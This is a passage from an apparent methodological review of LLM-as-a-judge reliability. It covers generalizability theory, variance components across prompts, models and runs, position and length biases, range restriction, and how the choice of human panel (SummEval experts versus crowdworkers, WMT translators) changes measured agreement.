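Judge Y scores one point higher than judge X on average. If that were the only difference, X would always be half a point below the answer's mean and Y half a point above it. This is true of answers 1 and 3, but each of the four scores for answers 2 and 4 is off by half a point. The squares of these errors add up to 1, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 3 gives a residual component of 0.33. The answer means have a variance of 2.5, which includes half the residual component because each mean averages two judges. The component for answers is therefore 2.5 − 0.33 / 2 = 2.33. The judge means have a variance of 0.5, which includes a quarter of the residual component because each mean averages four answers,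 so the component for judges is 0.5 − 0.33 / 4 = 0.42.

Two coefficients follow from these components:

relative coefficient = 2.33 / (2.33 + 0.33) = 0.88

absolute coefficient = 2.33 / (2.33 + 0.42 + 0.33) = 0.76

The relative (generalizability) coefficient doesn't count Judge Y's leniency as error, because it doesn't affect the ranking of the answers. The absolute (dependability) coefficient does, which is appropriate if answers have to reach a pass mark.

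With a single facet, these two coefficients are forms of the intraclass correlation, a common reliability statistic for numerical ratings. Statistical software usually labels them "consistency" and "absolute agreement", and papers that report an intraclass correlation should say which form they used. The single-rater reliability R₁ in the previous section is the consistency form, and the Spearman–Brown formula is the D-study for adding raters. But an intraclass correlation handles only one facet at a time, so one calculated between repeated runs doesn't measure how the scores would change with another prompt or model.

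### Prompts, models and repeated runs

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with three facets. In it, 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for more time on an assignment. Three language models score how appropriate each request is, from 0 to 5, under four wordings of the same instructions. Each model scores every request five times under each wording, for 7,200 scores in all. The data are simulated, so they show how the method works but not how any real model behaves.

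Each score is the sum of an overall mean and eight effects:

score = mean + p + q + m + pq + pm + qm + pqm + r

| Effect | What it represents | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response (p) | Some responses are better than others | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompt (q) | Some wordings lead to higher scores | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Model (m) | Some models are more lenient | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Response × prompt (pq) | Wordings rank the responses differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
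| Response × model (pm) | Models rank the responses differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Prompt × model (qm) | A wording raises some models' scores more than others' | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Response × prompt × model (pqm) | The ranking depends on the particular combination | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Run (r) | Scores change between runs, or for unexplained reasons | 0.108 | 6.7% |

If researchers average the scores over n_q prompts, n_m models and n_r runs, and each letter below stands for the variance of that effect, then

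relative error = pq / n_q + pm / n_m + pqm / (n_q × n_m) + r / (n_q × n_m × n_r)

absolute error = relative error + q / n_q + m / n_m + qm / (n_q × n_m)

Each coefficient is p / (p + error). For one score from one model under one prompt, the relative error is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, and the relative coefficient is 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74.

The usual check gives a more flattering result. Krippendorff's alpha between the five runs was 0.91 to 0.94 for the twelve combinations of prompt and model. Alpha is high because the prompt and the model stay the same from run to run, and so do their interactions with each response. The check therefore counts these interactions as signal:

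(1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / 1.475 = 0.93

The D-study shows what different ways of spending the same budget would achieve.

| Prompts | Models | Runs | Scores per response | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
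| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Repeating one prompt and model five times raises the relative coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, and unlimited repeats would raise it only to 0.80. Using two prompts with each of two models gives four scores per response and a coefficient of 0.88.

These figures treat the models as random, so they describe how well the scores would match those from other models of the same kind. If researchers will always use the same three models, they can treat them as fixed. The models' particular scoring tendencies then become part of what the scores measure, and the coefficient for four prompts and three models rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure is legitimate, but only for these three models.

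Estimates from a few prompts or models are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for differences in leniency between models runs from 0.02 to 4.14, because there are only three models. The interval for the response × model interaction is narrower, 0.13 to 0.19, because all 120 responses contribute to the estimate. Kishore recommends testing six to ten prompt wordings, which are easy to add.

The size of the prompt component also depends on which wordings count as versions of the same prompt. Kishore's versions differ in the order of the score descriptions, the role given to the model and the output format. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, allow only typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They treat a prompt with reordered criteria as a new instrument that needs its own test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement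 Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows how much this choice can matter. In an analysis of multiple-choice questions, prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score across four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result many responses were cut off before they gave one. Counting these responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing excluded this wording, which is reasonable if nobody would use it in practice.

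### Errors that every judge shares

Kishore also made the simulated models reward long responses more than people do, whatever the prompt. Three simulated people scored the same responses, and Kishore compared their scores with the average of twelve model scores per response, one for each combination of prompt and model. This average had a correlation of 0.88 with the people's mean scores, and the two sets of scores had almost the same mean. Its weighted kappa with individual people was 0.72, which was 0.09 higher than the kappa between two people. By every customary benchmark, the models could replace a human rater, even though their average rose by 0.23 points relative to the people's for every additional 9.5 words.

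The variance components don't reveal this fault either. Every combination of prompt and model gives longer responses higher scores, so the effect of length is counted in the response component and makes the scores look more reliable. A single model score has a relative coefficient of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for a single person's score, but their relative errors are nearly the same (0.386 and 0.391). The model's coefficient is higher almost entirely because its scores vary more between responses, with a variance of 1.089 compared with 0.871 for people, and some of that extra variance is due to length.

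Kishore found the fault by testing whether the gap between the models' and the people's scores grew with length. This test can mislead if the models use a wider range of scores, because the gap will then grow with anything related to quality. Kishore therefore suggests also controlling for the people's mean score. The test can't detect a bias that the people share with the models.

There is evidence of shared errors in real data too. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models' ratings were more closely related to one another than to trained experts' ratings. They also compared the models' ratings with an estimate of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year. Keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed often made the match with pupils' learning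 worse. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that their ratings are right, although a year's learning is a noisy standard for judging a single lesson.

Hardy and Kim then decomposed the variation in the squared difference between the models' ratings and the learning estimates. The choice of model accounted for 7% of this variation and the choice of prompt for 2%, and they conclude that switching models or prompts would do little to fix the problem. But interactions involving the model accounted for roughly another 40%, mostly because models erred on different lessons. The models were therefore not interchangeable, although none was consistently much better than the rest. The 2% estimate for prompts is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%.

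### Essays, safety ratings and rankings of AI systems

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) uses writing from 30 students of Chinese, who each wrote two stories and two replies to emails. Two trained examiners and seven AI models, from GPT-3.5 to o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The object of measurement is the student, and the facets are the task and the rater. These are the shares of variance for the emails, calculated from the study's variance components.

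| Source of variation | Human raters | AI raters |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 44% | 25% |
| Task | 9% | 0% |
| Rater | 8% | 0% |
| Student × task | 26% | 31% |
| Student × rater | 5% | 2% |
| Task × rater | 0% | 14% |
| Student × task × rater, or unexplained | 8% | 29% |

The student × task component is large for both groups because some students wrote one email much better than the other. No rater can remove this variation. It counts as error if the scores are meant to show how well students write emails in general, since the task is then random, but as signal if they are meant to measure only these particular emails, since the task is then fixed.

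| Reliability of one rater's score for one text | Human, stories | Human, emails | AI, stories | AI, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task fixed | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Task random | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The first row corresponds to the inter-rater correlation that studies usually report. The examiners' 0.85 is evidence that a second examiner would score the same emails similarly, but not that one email is enough to judge a student. If each student wrote a single email, the components imply that even unlimited human raters would raise the 0.54 only to 0.63.

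The AI raters were less consistent with one another than the examiners were. With two texts of each type and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for AI. The AI coefficients reflect the effect of replacing one model with another, and the models varied widely in ability, so a single good model might agree with people much better than these figures suggest. For emails, the average of one person and two models was less reliable than the average of one person and one model, because it gave the models two thirds of the weight. With only 30 students and two examiners, all of these estimates are rough.

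The breakdown differs when researchers want a single average rather than a score for each item. Messing analyzed three AI judges that decided whether 141 chatbot responses to hazardous requests were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety rating, and differences between items in the same hazard category for 20.8%. Judges' disagreements about particular items added 16.7%, and differences in how prompt wording affected each judge added 12.4%. The overall effect of wording and run-to-run noise each contributed less than 0.5%.

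Run-to-run noise was considerable for individual items, but it mostly cancels out when averaged over many. But a lenient judge raises the average no matter how many items there are. Messing's D-study predicts that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

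Confidence intervals that ignore the choice of judge can become less trustworthy as the sample grows, because more comparisons narrow the interval around the chosen judge's own average. Messing simulated this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, taking the average over three judges and five prompts as the truth. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained this average only 78% of the time.

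Benchmarks have a similar limit when their purpose is to rank AI systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 judgments of 42 systems from nine judges, with three runs each. With one judge and more and more items, the relative coefficient approaches

ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system × judge variance)

A system × judge interaction occurs when a judge favors certain systems more than other judges do. Adding items can't reduce it, because the judge favors the same systems on every item, so it puts a ceiling on reliability. On MT-Bench questions, the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges. It rose to 0.80 when an outdated judge, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate were excluded. A reliability figure therefore needs a description of the judges it applies to. If a benchmark's users care only about the opinion of its one official judge, that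 judge is fixed and the ceiling disappears.

Better instructions can help more than extra judges. Anand first used a generic scale from 0 to 5, then MT-Bench's instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for some questions. On matched data, the change reduced the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.80 from 18 to 3. Asking judges to pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring each one, raised the ceiling to 0.99 in a smaller test with 11 systems, but it also added a new facet, the order of the answers.

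### High stability with position bias

Researchers can't detect a judge's preference for one position by repeating its runs with the answers in the same order. Norman and colleagues measured both stability and position bias, with caching disabled and the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, set to zero. On MT-Bench, the small open model Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 between repeated runs, the highest of the 17 judges they tested this way. But its position bias, defined as the distance between the first answer's win rate and one half, was 0.192, the worst of all 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a stability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

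These bias figures don't quite fit the definition. If a judge sees every pair in both orders and always names a winner, only the pairs on which its verdict changes can move the first answer's win rate away from one half, so the bias can be at most half the share of changed verdicts. For Qwen 3 8B, that share was 18.9%, which would allow a bias of at most about 0.09. Ties or a different way of counting might explain the discrepancy. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret and supports the same conclusion. Swapping the answers changed almost a fifth of this model's verdicts, while repeating the run changed hardly any. On JudgeBench, where one answer is correct, swapping changed 36.7% of its verdicts, but stability was still 0.979.

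Each pair's order stays the same in every run, so the order effect becomes part of the signal variance. Presenting each pair in both orders separates the order effect from the signal, and averaging the results removes any constant advantage of one position. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting 8.6 points from every system's score wouldn't correct it.

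A judge's ratings can vary substantially between runs, even with identical settings. Haldar and Hockenmaier left the models' randomness on, and alpha between runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 across three open models that checked summaries for factual errors, and from 0.27 to 0.56 on MT-Bench. Turning the randomness off makes a judge's ratings repeatable, but it didn't make them more accurate. The best model's balanced accuracy on the summaries (the average of its sensitivity and specificity) was 79.4% for a single random run, 79.2% without randomness, and 80.6% for a majority vote over three random runs.

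Technical faults can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. In Anand's study, the service at first answered 99.8% of the repeated requests with a stored copy of an earlier response. Run-to-run noise appeared to be zero until Anand noticed that the responses had the same identifiers.

Human raters are often not given the same test. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks have no data on how consistently an annotator rates the same item. Without repeated ratings, a person's lasting disagreement with colleagues can't be distinguished from a momentary slip, so Kishore's human component of 0.391 combines the two. The choice of panel is another source of variation, as SummEval's two panels showed.

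### One judge under one prompt

When a study uses one judge with one prompt, no variance component belongs to the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows what can go wrong with KR-20, a reliability coefficient for tests made of yes-or-no items. Researchers can calculate it from a judge's verdicts alone, which makes it tempting. KR-20 measures whether the items on a checklist rank responses consistently. If K is the number of items,

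KR-20 = response variance / (response variance + residual variance / K)

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, and chose which items each answer would satisfy, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its outputs were readable. It was wrong about 4.72% of the items, nearly always because it accepted one that the answer didn't satisfy. KR-20 was 0.5223 on its verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. A perfect judge would also have scored about 0.52, so that figure can't be taken as the judge's reliability.

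The value is low because whether an answer satisfies one item only weakly predicts whether it satisfies another. The average correlation between items was 0.098, and Spearman–Brown with ten items gives 10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52. The two values match so closely partly by luck. If the judge had made the same number of mistakes at random, KR-20 would have been about 0.47. Its mistakes tended to cluster in the same answers, which made the items look more consistent and raised the coefficient.

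Zhu then simulated sets of answers whose quality varied by different amounts, and judges that made random mistakes. These are the average KR-20 values.

| Chance that an answer satisfies an item | Perfect judge | Judge wrong on 4.72% of items | Judge wrong on 20% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| From 30% to 70%, depending on the answer | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
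| From 10% to 90%, depending on the answer | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The same judge's agreement score can range from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on the answers it grades. A judge that is wrong on a fifth of the items scores higher on the most varied set of answers than a perfect judge scores on the moderately varied set.

Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels too, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects an item. Researchers without correct labels can instead vary the wording of the instructions and estimate how much it contributes to the variation in scores. Repeated runs can't replace this, because a judge that gives identical scores each time, as one did in a small pilot, has a run-to-run reliability of 1.00 even if its scores depend on the wording. Zhu simulated a judge like this whose scores did depend on the wording. With three wordings,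 the absolute coefficient averaged 0.87, which correctly shows that the judge is not perfectly reliable. But most individual simulated studies gave values between 0.67 and 0.99, so three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

A reliability coefficient depends on the items even when researchers vary the prompt. Choi and colleagues tested seven judges with slightly altered prompts and estimated how much of the variation in scores reflected real differences in quality. They conclude that a model is not capable of judging if this share is under 0.7. Zhu objects that the share also depends on how much the items differ, and the simulation supports the objection. A low value could therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the items were too similar.

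### Prevalence and the spread of items

Reliability coefficients depend on the items because they all have the same form:

reliability = variance between items / (variance between items + error variance)

Suppose a judge's errors have a variance of 0.25, so its scores are typically off by half a point. If the items' true scores have a variance of 1, reliability is 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. On a more uniform set of items, whose true scores have a variance of 0.25, reliability falls to 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50, although the judge's errors are the same size. Psychologists call this effect range restriction.

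With two labels, prevalence determines the variance of the true labels. If a share p of the items are failures, coded 1, and the rest are coded 0, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the items are failures and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is. Gwet's formula for kappa, given earlier with the prevalence table, has the same form as the reliability formula. The term c × p(1 − p) is the variation the two raters share, and (1 − A) / 2, half their rate of disagreement, is the error variance. Kappa is therefore an absolute coefficient for binary labels, apart from a small correction for sample size.

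The table of 100 answers in the first section confirms this. The two raters both said "met" on 40% of the answers, where chance would produce 25%, so their shared variance is 0.15. They disagreed on 20%, so the error variance is 0.10. The coefficient is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60, which is also their kappa. The fall in kappa when failures are rare is therefore a form of range restriction.

A low coefficient is still informative if the judge has to distinguish very similar items. When Anand compared only ten recent leading models, differences between systems accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four sets of questions. Such close competitors are harder to separate, and a coefficient from a more varied group would overstate how well the judge can do it. A test set should therefore vary about as much as the items the judge will score in use.

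If the spread in use is unknown or likely to change, researchers should report the size of the judge's errors alongside the coefficient. In Kishore's simulation, one score from one model has an absolute error variance of 0.525, so it typically differs from the average over all prompts and models by √0.525 = 0.72 points. That figure is easier to use than a coefficient of 0.67 when setting a pass mark on a scale from 0 to 5.

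## Which people was the evaluator compared with, and what were they asked?

A judge's agreement with people also depends on who those people are and how researchers phrase the question. Variance components describe how the members of one panel differ, so they can't be used to predict what another panel would have said. Narayanan compared panels on SummEval, one of the few datasets in which two separate groups rated the same items, and found that changing the panel mattered more than making the judge 64 times larger.

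### One judge and two panels

SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 summarization systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency, and relevance (whether it picked out the important content). According to the paper that introduced the dataset, *SummEval* (2020), the experts had all written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and needed at least 10,000 approved tasks. Both groups received the same instructions.

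Narayanan had an open model, Qwen2.5 32B, score the same summaries and calculated these correlations.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and the experts' mean | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge and the crowd's mean | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts' mean and the crowd's mean | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the mean of the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

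The judge agrees fairly well with the experts but hardly at all with the crowd. The experts don't predict the crowd's scores any better than the judge does, so its low correlation with the crowd isn't a sign of a weak judge. Narayanan also tested five smaller versions of the model, starting at 0.5 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

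Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the gap either. The crowd's mean rating has a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83, depending on the quality rated, and the experts' mean rating has a reliability of 0.71 to 0.96. Correcting for noise in the crowd's relevance scores, by dividing by their ceiling of 0.91, raises the judge's correlation only from 0.07 to 0.08. A researcher who had only one group's labels would find them reliable in either case, but would reject the judge if the labels came from the crowd and might approve it if they came from the experts.

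### What each panel's scores reflect

SummEval is used to compare summarization systems, so its labels should differ between systems. Narayanan measured how much they differ with eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups.

| | Article 1, system A | Article 1, system B | Article 2, system A | Article 2, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' score | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
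| Crowd's score | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The experts' scores have a mean of 3, and their squared distances from it add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. System A averages 4.5 and system B averages 1.5. If every score equaled its system's average, the squared distances would add up to 4 × 1.5² = 9. Eta squared for systems is therefore 9 / 10 = 0.90. For the crowd it is 0, because both systems average 3 and all the variation in the crowd's scores is between articles.

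In the real data, differences between systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' mean scores, depending on which quality was rated, but only about 1% for the crowd, roughly what random scores would give. The crowd's labels therefore can't rank the systems, however consistent they are. Differences between articles explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with 6% expected by chance.

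The original SummEval paper suggests that the crowdworkers didn't separate the four qualities and let their overall impression affect every score. In one example, the experts lowered the fluency score of a summary that repeated phrases but was factually correct, while the crowdworkers lowered its consistency score. This can't be the whole explanation, because Narayanan found that the crowd's overall scores hardly correlated with the experts' either (0.07). The crowd's scores were also almost unrelated to summary length.

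About 83% of the variation in the crowdworkers' mean scores is consistent across workers, but systems and articles together account for at most 17%. About two thirds of the variation must therefore come from some unexplained property of individual summaries that the experts' scores don't reflect.

A data error could produce this pattern. If the dataset matched the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the workers would still agree with one another and their scores would still vary by article. But the scores would carry no information about the systems and would barely correlate with the experts' scores. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduce published values of alpha, but such a mix-up wouldn't change alpha. This is a conjecture, and neither paper reports such an error. It could be tested by having new crowdworkers rate a sample of the summaries. Even if it is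 right, the reliability figures did not reveal the problem.

The experts also had a second round in which they saw one another's scores, while the crowdworkers only rated alone. That round covered only disagreements of more than 2 points, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the data don't show how much of the gap comes from expertise and how much from procedure. Narayanan warns against reading the result as evidence that crowdworkers do poor work.

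The study covers one dataset and one family of judges. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to validate judges, and only SummEval allowed this comparison item by item. Most of the others don't identify two groups of raters, and some publish only a combined label, which makes disagreement between groups impossible to detect.

### Professional and crowd ratings of translations

Researchers in machine translation found a similar problem earlier. The annual WMT competition had collected human scores from 0 to 100 for the translations entered in 2020. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) collected three new sets of ratings for the same material. Professional translators marked every error and its severity, other professionals scored each segment from 0 to 6, and crowdworkers used the same scale.

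Freitag and colleagues treat the error marking as the standard. Their published averages show how many pairs of systems (which include human translators) each of the other sets of ratings puts in the same order as the error marking does.

| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own, 0 to 100 | 29 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 pairs | 27 of 45 pairs |
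| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 pairs | 44 of 45 pairs |

For Chinese to English, WMT's ratings agreed with the error marking on which of two systems was better no more often than chance. Much of the disagreement came from the human translation, which ranked last of nine in WMT's ratings and first in the error marking. Among the eight machine systems alone, the two sets of ratings agreed on 18 of 28 pairs.

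The two groups that used the 0-to-6 scale answered the same question, so the gap between them is better evidence that the choice of people matters. Some of the gap may be noise, because three professionals rated each segment but only one crowdworker did. WMT's rating procedure also differed. For Chinese to English, its crowdworkers compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese source. For English to German, its raters were researchers and translators, so a lack of expertise can't fully explain why their ranking differs from the professionals'.

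The procedure also affected ratings of individual segments. The two groups of professionals ranked the systems almost identically, but their scores for individual segments had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.5.

These differences changed how closely automatic metrics appeared to agree with humans. For English to German, the metrics' average Kendall correlation with human scores of the machine systems was 0.44 using WMT's ratings and 0.64 using the professionals' error marking. For Chinese to English, it rose from 0.31 to 0.44, and the order of the metrics also changed. Freitag and colleagues found that most metrics matched the error marking better than WMT's human raters did. But the metrics were poor at scoring human translations above machine translations. When Freitag and colleagues included the human translations, the average correlations with the error marking fell to 0.12 and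 0.16.

### Consistent raters can measure the wrong quality

Researchers sometimes choose a panel because its members agree with each other. *HaRiM+* (2022), which introduces a metric for summaries, justifies using SummEval's expert labels partly because the experts agreed more after their second round. Before that round, the crowdworkers' agreement (an alpha of 0.49) was higher than the experts', so the same reasoning would have favored the crowdworkers.

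Low agreement can still be a useful warning. *LongEval* (2023) asked people to find errors planted in summaries. Mechanical Turk workers were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15, while freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Accuracy is the better reason to hire the freelancers, because a panel whose members all misunderstood the task in the same way could also have a kappa of 0.71 but wouldn't be right 90% of the time.

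Different kinds of raters sometimes agree more than SummEval's did. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert's kappa with individual crowdworkers averaged 0.65, compared with 0.47 among the crowdworkers. We'd expect this if the expert understood the task as the crowdworkers did but made fewer mistakes. In *AmbiSteer* (2026), which tests how AI models answer ambiguous questions about images, a judge agreed with one of the paper's authors on 91% of items and with a student annotator on 90%. Both people answered a yes-or-no question using the judge's written criteria, which left little room for different interpretations.

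### Items with more than one defensible label

Even a well-chosen panel can give misleading labels if the question allows only one answer when several are reasonable. A reply may be rude in one culture and friendly in another, or the word "rude" may be too vague to settle the case. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, and distinguish two ways of asking for a label. In forced-choice elicitation, raters must pick one option, while in response-set elicitation they pick every option they consider reasonable.

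Suppose people and two judges label 100 replies as rude or not rude. People consider both labels reasonable for 40 borderline replies, but when they have to choose, they pick "not rude" to give the writer the benefit of the doubt.

| | Clearly rude (20) | Borderline (40) | Clearly polite (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, forced choice | Rude | Not rude | Not rude |
| People, response set | Rude | Either | Not rude |
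| Cautious judge | Rude on 10, not rude on 10 | Not rude | Not rude |
| Strict judge | Rude | Rude | Not rude |

The cautious judge agrees with the forced choices on 90 replies and the strict judge on 60. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is also higher for the cautious judge (0.62) than for the strict one (0.29). The order reverses when the judges are compared with the response sets, where the cautious judge gives an acceptable label to 90 replies and the strict judge to all 100. The cautious judge misses half of the clearly rude replies, but it scores higher under forced choice because it resolves borderline cases as people do.

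The forced choices would look the same if people had considered the 40 borderline replies clearly polite, and in that case the cautious judge really would make fewer mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that whenever raters can choose more response sets than there are single options, infinitely many patterns of response sets fit the same forced choices, so collecting more forced choices doesn't solve the problem.

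With response sets, any label counts as correct on the borderline replies, so only the other 60 test the judge. To avoid this, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets from the judge too and comparing how often the judge and people accept each label. If 80% of people would accept "rude" for a reply and the judge accepts it in half of its runs, the squared difference is 0.3² = 0.09. Averaging these squared differences gives an error score that penalizes a judge for always or never accepting a label on which people are divided.

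Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the most extreme case, the judge they chose by forced-choice agreement performed 31% worse than the one they chose by response sets. The code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* includes an example in which the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks fourth under forced choice.

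The existing human labels were forced choices, so the researchers had to estimate the response sets, and the result can depend heavily on how they do it. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), examined online comments that people had labeled for toxicity. It varied the assumed share of raters choosing "not toxic or hard to say" who would also have accepted "toxic". It then measured how often a judge and the panel would remove the same comments under a rule that removes a comment when at least half of raters accept "toxic".

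| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Forced-choice agreement selects Claude 3.5 Sonnet whatever share is assumed. At an assumed share of 30%, that choice is 34% worse than Mistral Small (0.55 against 0.84), which was the earlier version's main result. However, Mistral Small's figures suggest that it labelled nearly every comment toxic. Raising the assumed share can only add comments to the panel's removal list. As the share rises, Mistral Small goes from matching 6% of the panel's decisions to matching all of them, although its own labels stay the same. This can happen only if about 94% of comments joined the list and Mistral Small had labelled all of those toxic. The measure is raw agreement between decisions, so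 a judge that flags everything scores well when most comments count as toxic. The 34% difference is therefore weak evidence that forced choice led to the wrong judge.

The same version also used simulated ratings to find out when forced choice does harm. Forced choice was unreliable for selecting a judge when people and judges leaned in opposite directions on borderline items. Random mistakes by the human raters usually mattered less, because they affect the scores of all the judges. When raters could also answer "maybe", one rating per item selected judges as good as three ratings per item did without that option.

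In a pairwise comparison, a tie option has the same purpose, unless the instructions discourage raters from using it, as MT-Bench's did. Clearer criteria also help but rarely remove all ambiguity from a quality such as helpfulness. For datasets that already contain forced choices, the repository advises collecting both forced-choice and response-set labels on about 100 items and using them to estimate the response sets for the rest. Response sets may be easier for raters when there are two or three options, and slower when there are many.

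### Naming the panel and the question

An agreement figure depends on the judge, the human raters and the question each was given. Researchers should therefore report who the raters were, how they were recruited, what instructions they received and whether they could see one another's labels. They should also publish the judge's prompt, because the judge's task may differ from the raters'. Narayanan's judge, for example, used newly written criteria instead of the instructions given to SummEval's raters.

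Many papers leave out basic details about their human evaluation. *LongEval* found that 16 of the 43 papers it surveyed on long summaries didn't say what kind of annotators they used. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a survey in which only 7 of 71 papers on human evaluation of summaries described any quality control.

When a study has several kinds of raters, separate agreement figures are more useful than a pooled one. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) checked its judges against the paper's first author, three volunteers and two AI models, and reported agreement with each group. It also gave a pooled figure for all six raters, which is hard to interpret as agreement with humans because two of them are AI models.

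### When people's preferences are the target

A panel can't be wrong about its own preferences. If a company wants its chatbot to give answers that users like, the judge should predict the users' opinion, and an expert's disagreement is irrelevant. This is partly true of relevance too, since readers want different things from a summary. But a panel can be wrong about factual consistency, because whether a summary contradicts its article doesn't depend on what readers prefer. SummEval's two panels had a correlation of 0.01 on factual consistency.

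Where the objection holds, the panel has to be a sample of the people whose preferences count. Suppose 80% of a product's users want short answers and 20% want detailed ones, and a judge agrees with the first group on 90% of comparisons and with the second on 50%. Its average agreement across users is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 82%. A panel with equal numbers from both groups would give 70%, and a panel drawn only from the larger group would give 90%. Results for each group should appear beside the average, because even the correct average hides that the judge does no better than chance for a fifth of users. *Judge's Verdict* acknowledges that its annotators were all from North America and that their ratings may reflect that background.

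Researchers also have to decide how to combine conflicting judgments. If 30% of users find a reply offensive, a majority vote labels it inoffensive, but a company may still want to block it. Guerdan and colleagues treat the share of users who must object before a reply counts as offensive as a policy decision, which can't be derived from an agreement statistic.

The number of people matters as well as the number of items. If the same three people rate 1,000 replies, we may learn their judgments very precisely but learn little about those of other users. Having 300 people rate ten replies each takes the same number of ratings and still gives every reply three labels, but it represents the users much better.

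## What test would show that an evaluator can stand in for a human rater?

Once researchers have chosen a panel and a clear question, they can test whether the judge could replace one panel member without loss. Finding no statistically significant difference between the judge's agreement and a person's supports equivalence only if the study would have detected a difference large enough to matter. Researchers commonly take such a finding to mean that the two are equally good, but a small study often finds no significant difference even when the judge is much worse.

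### Non-inferiority and equivalence

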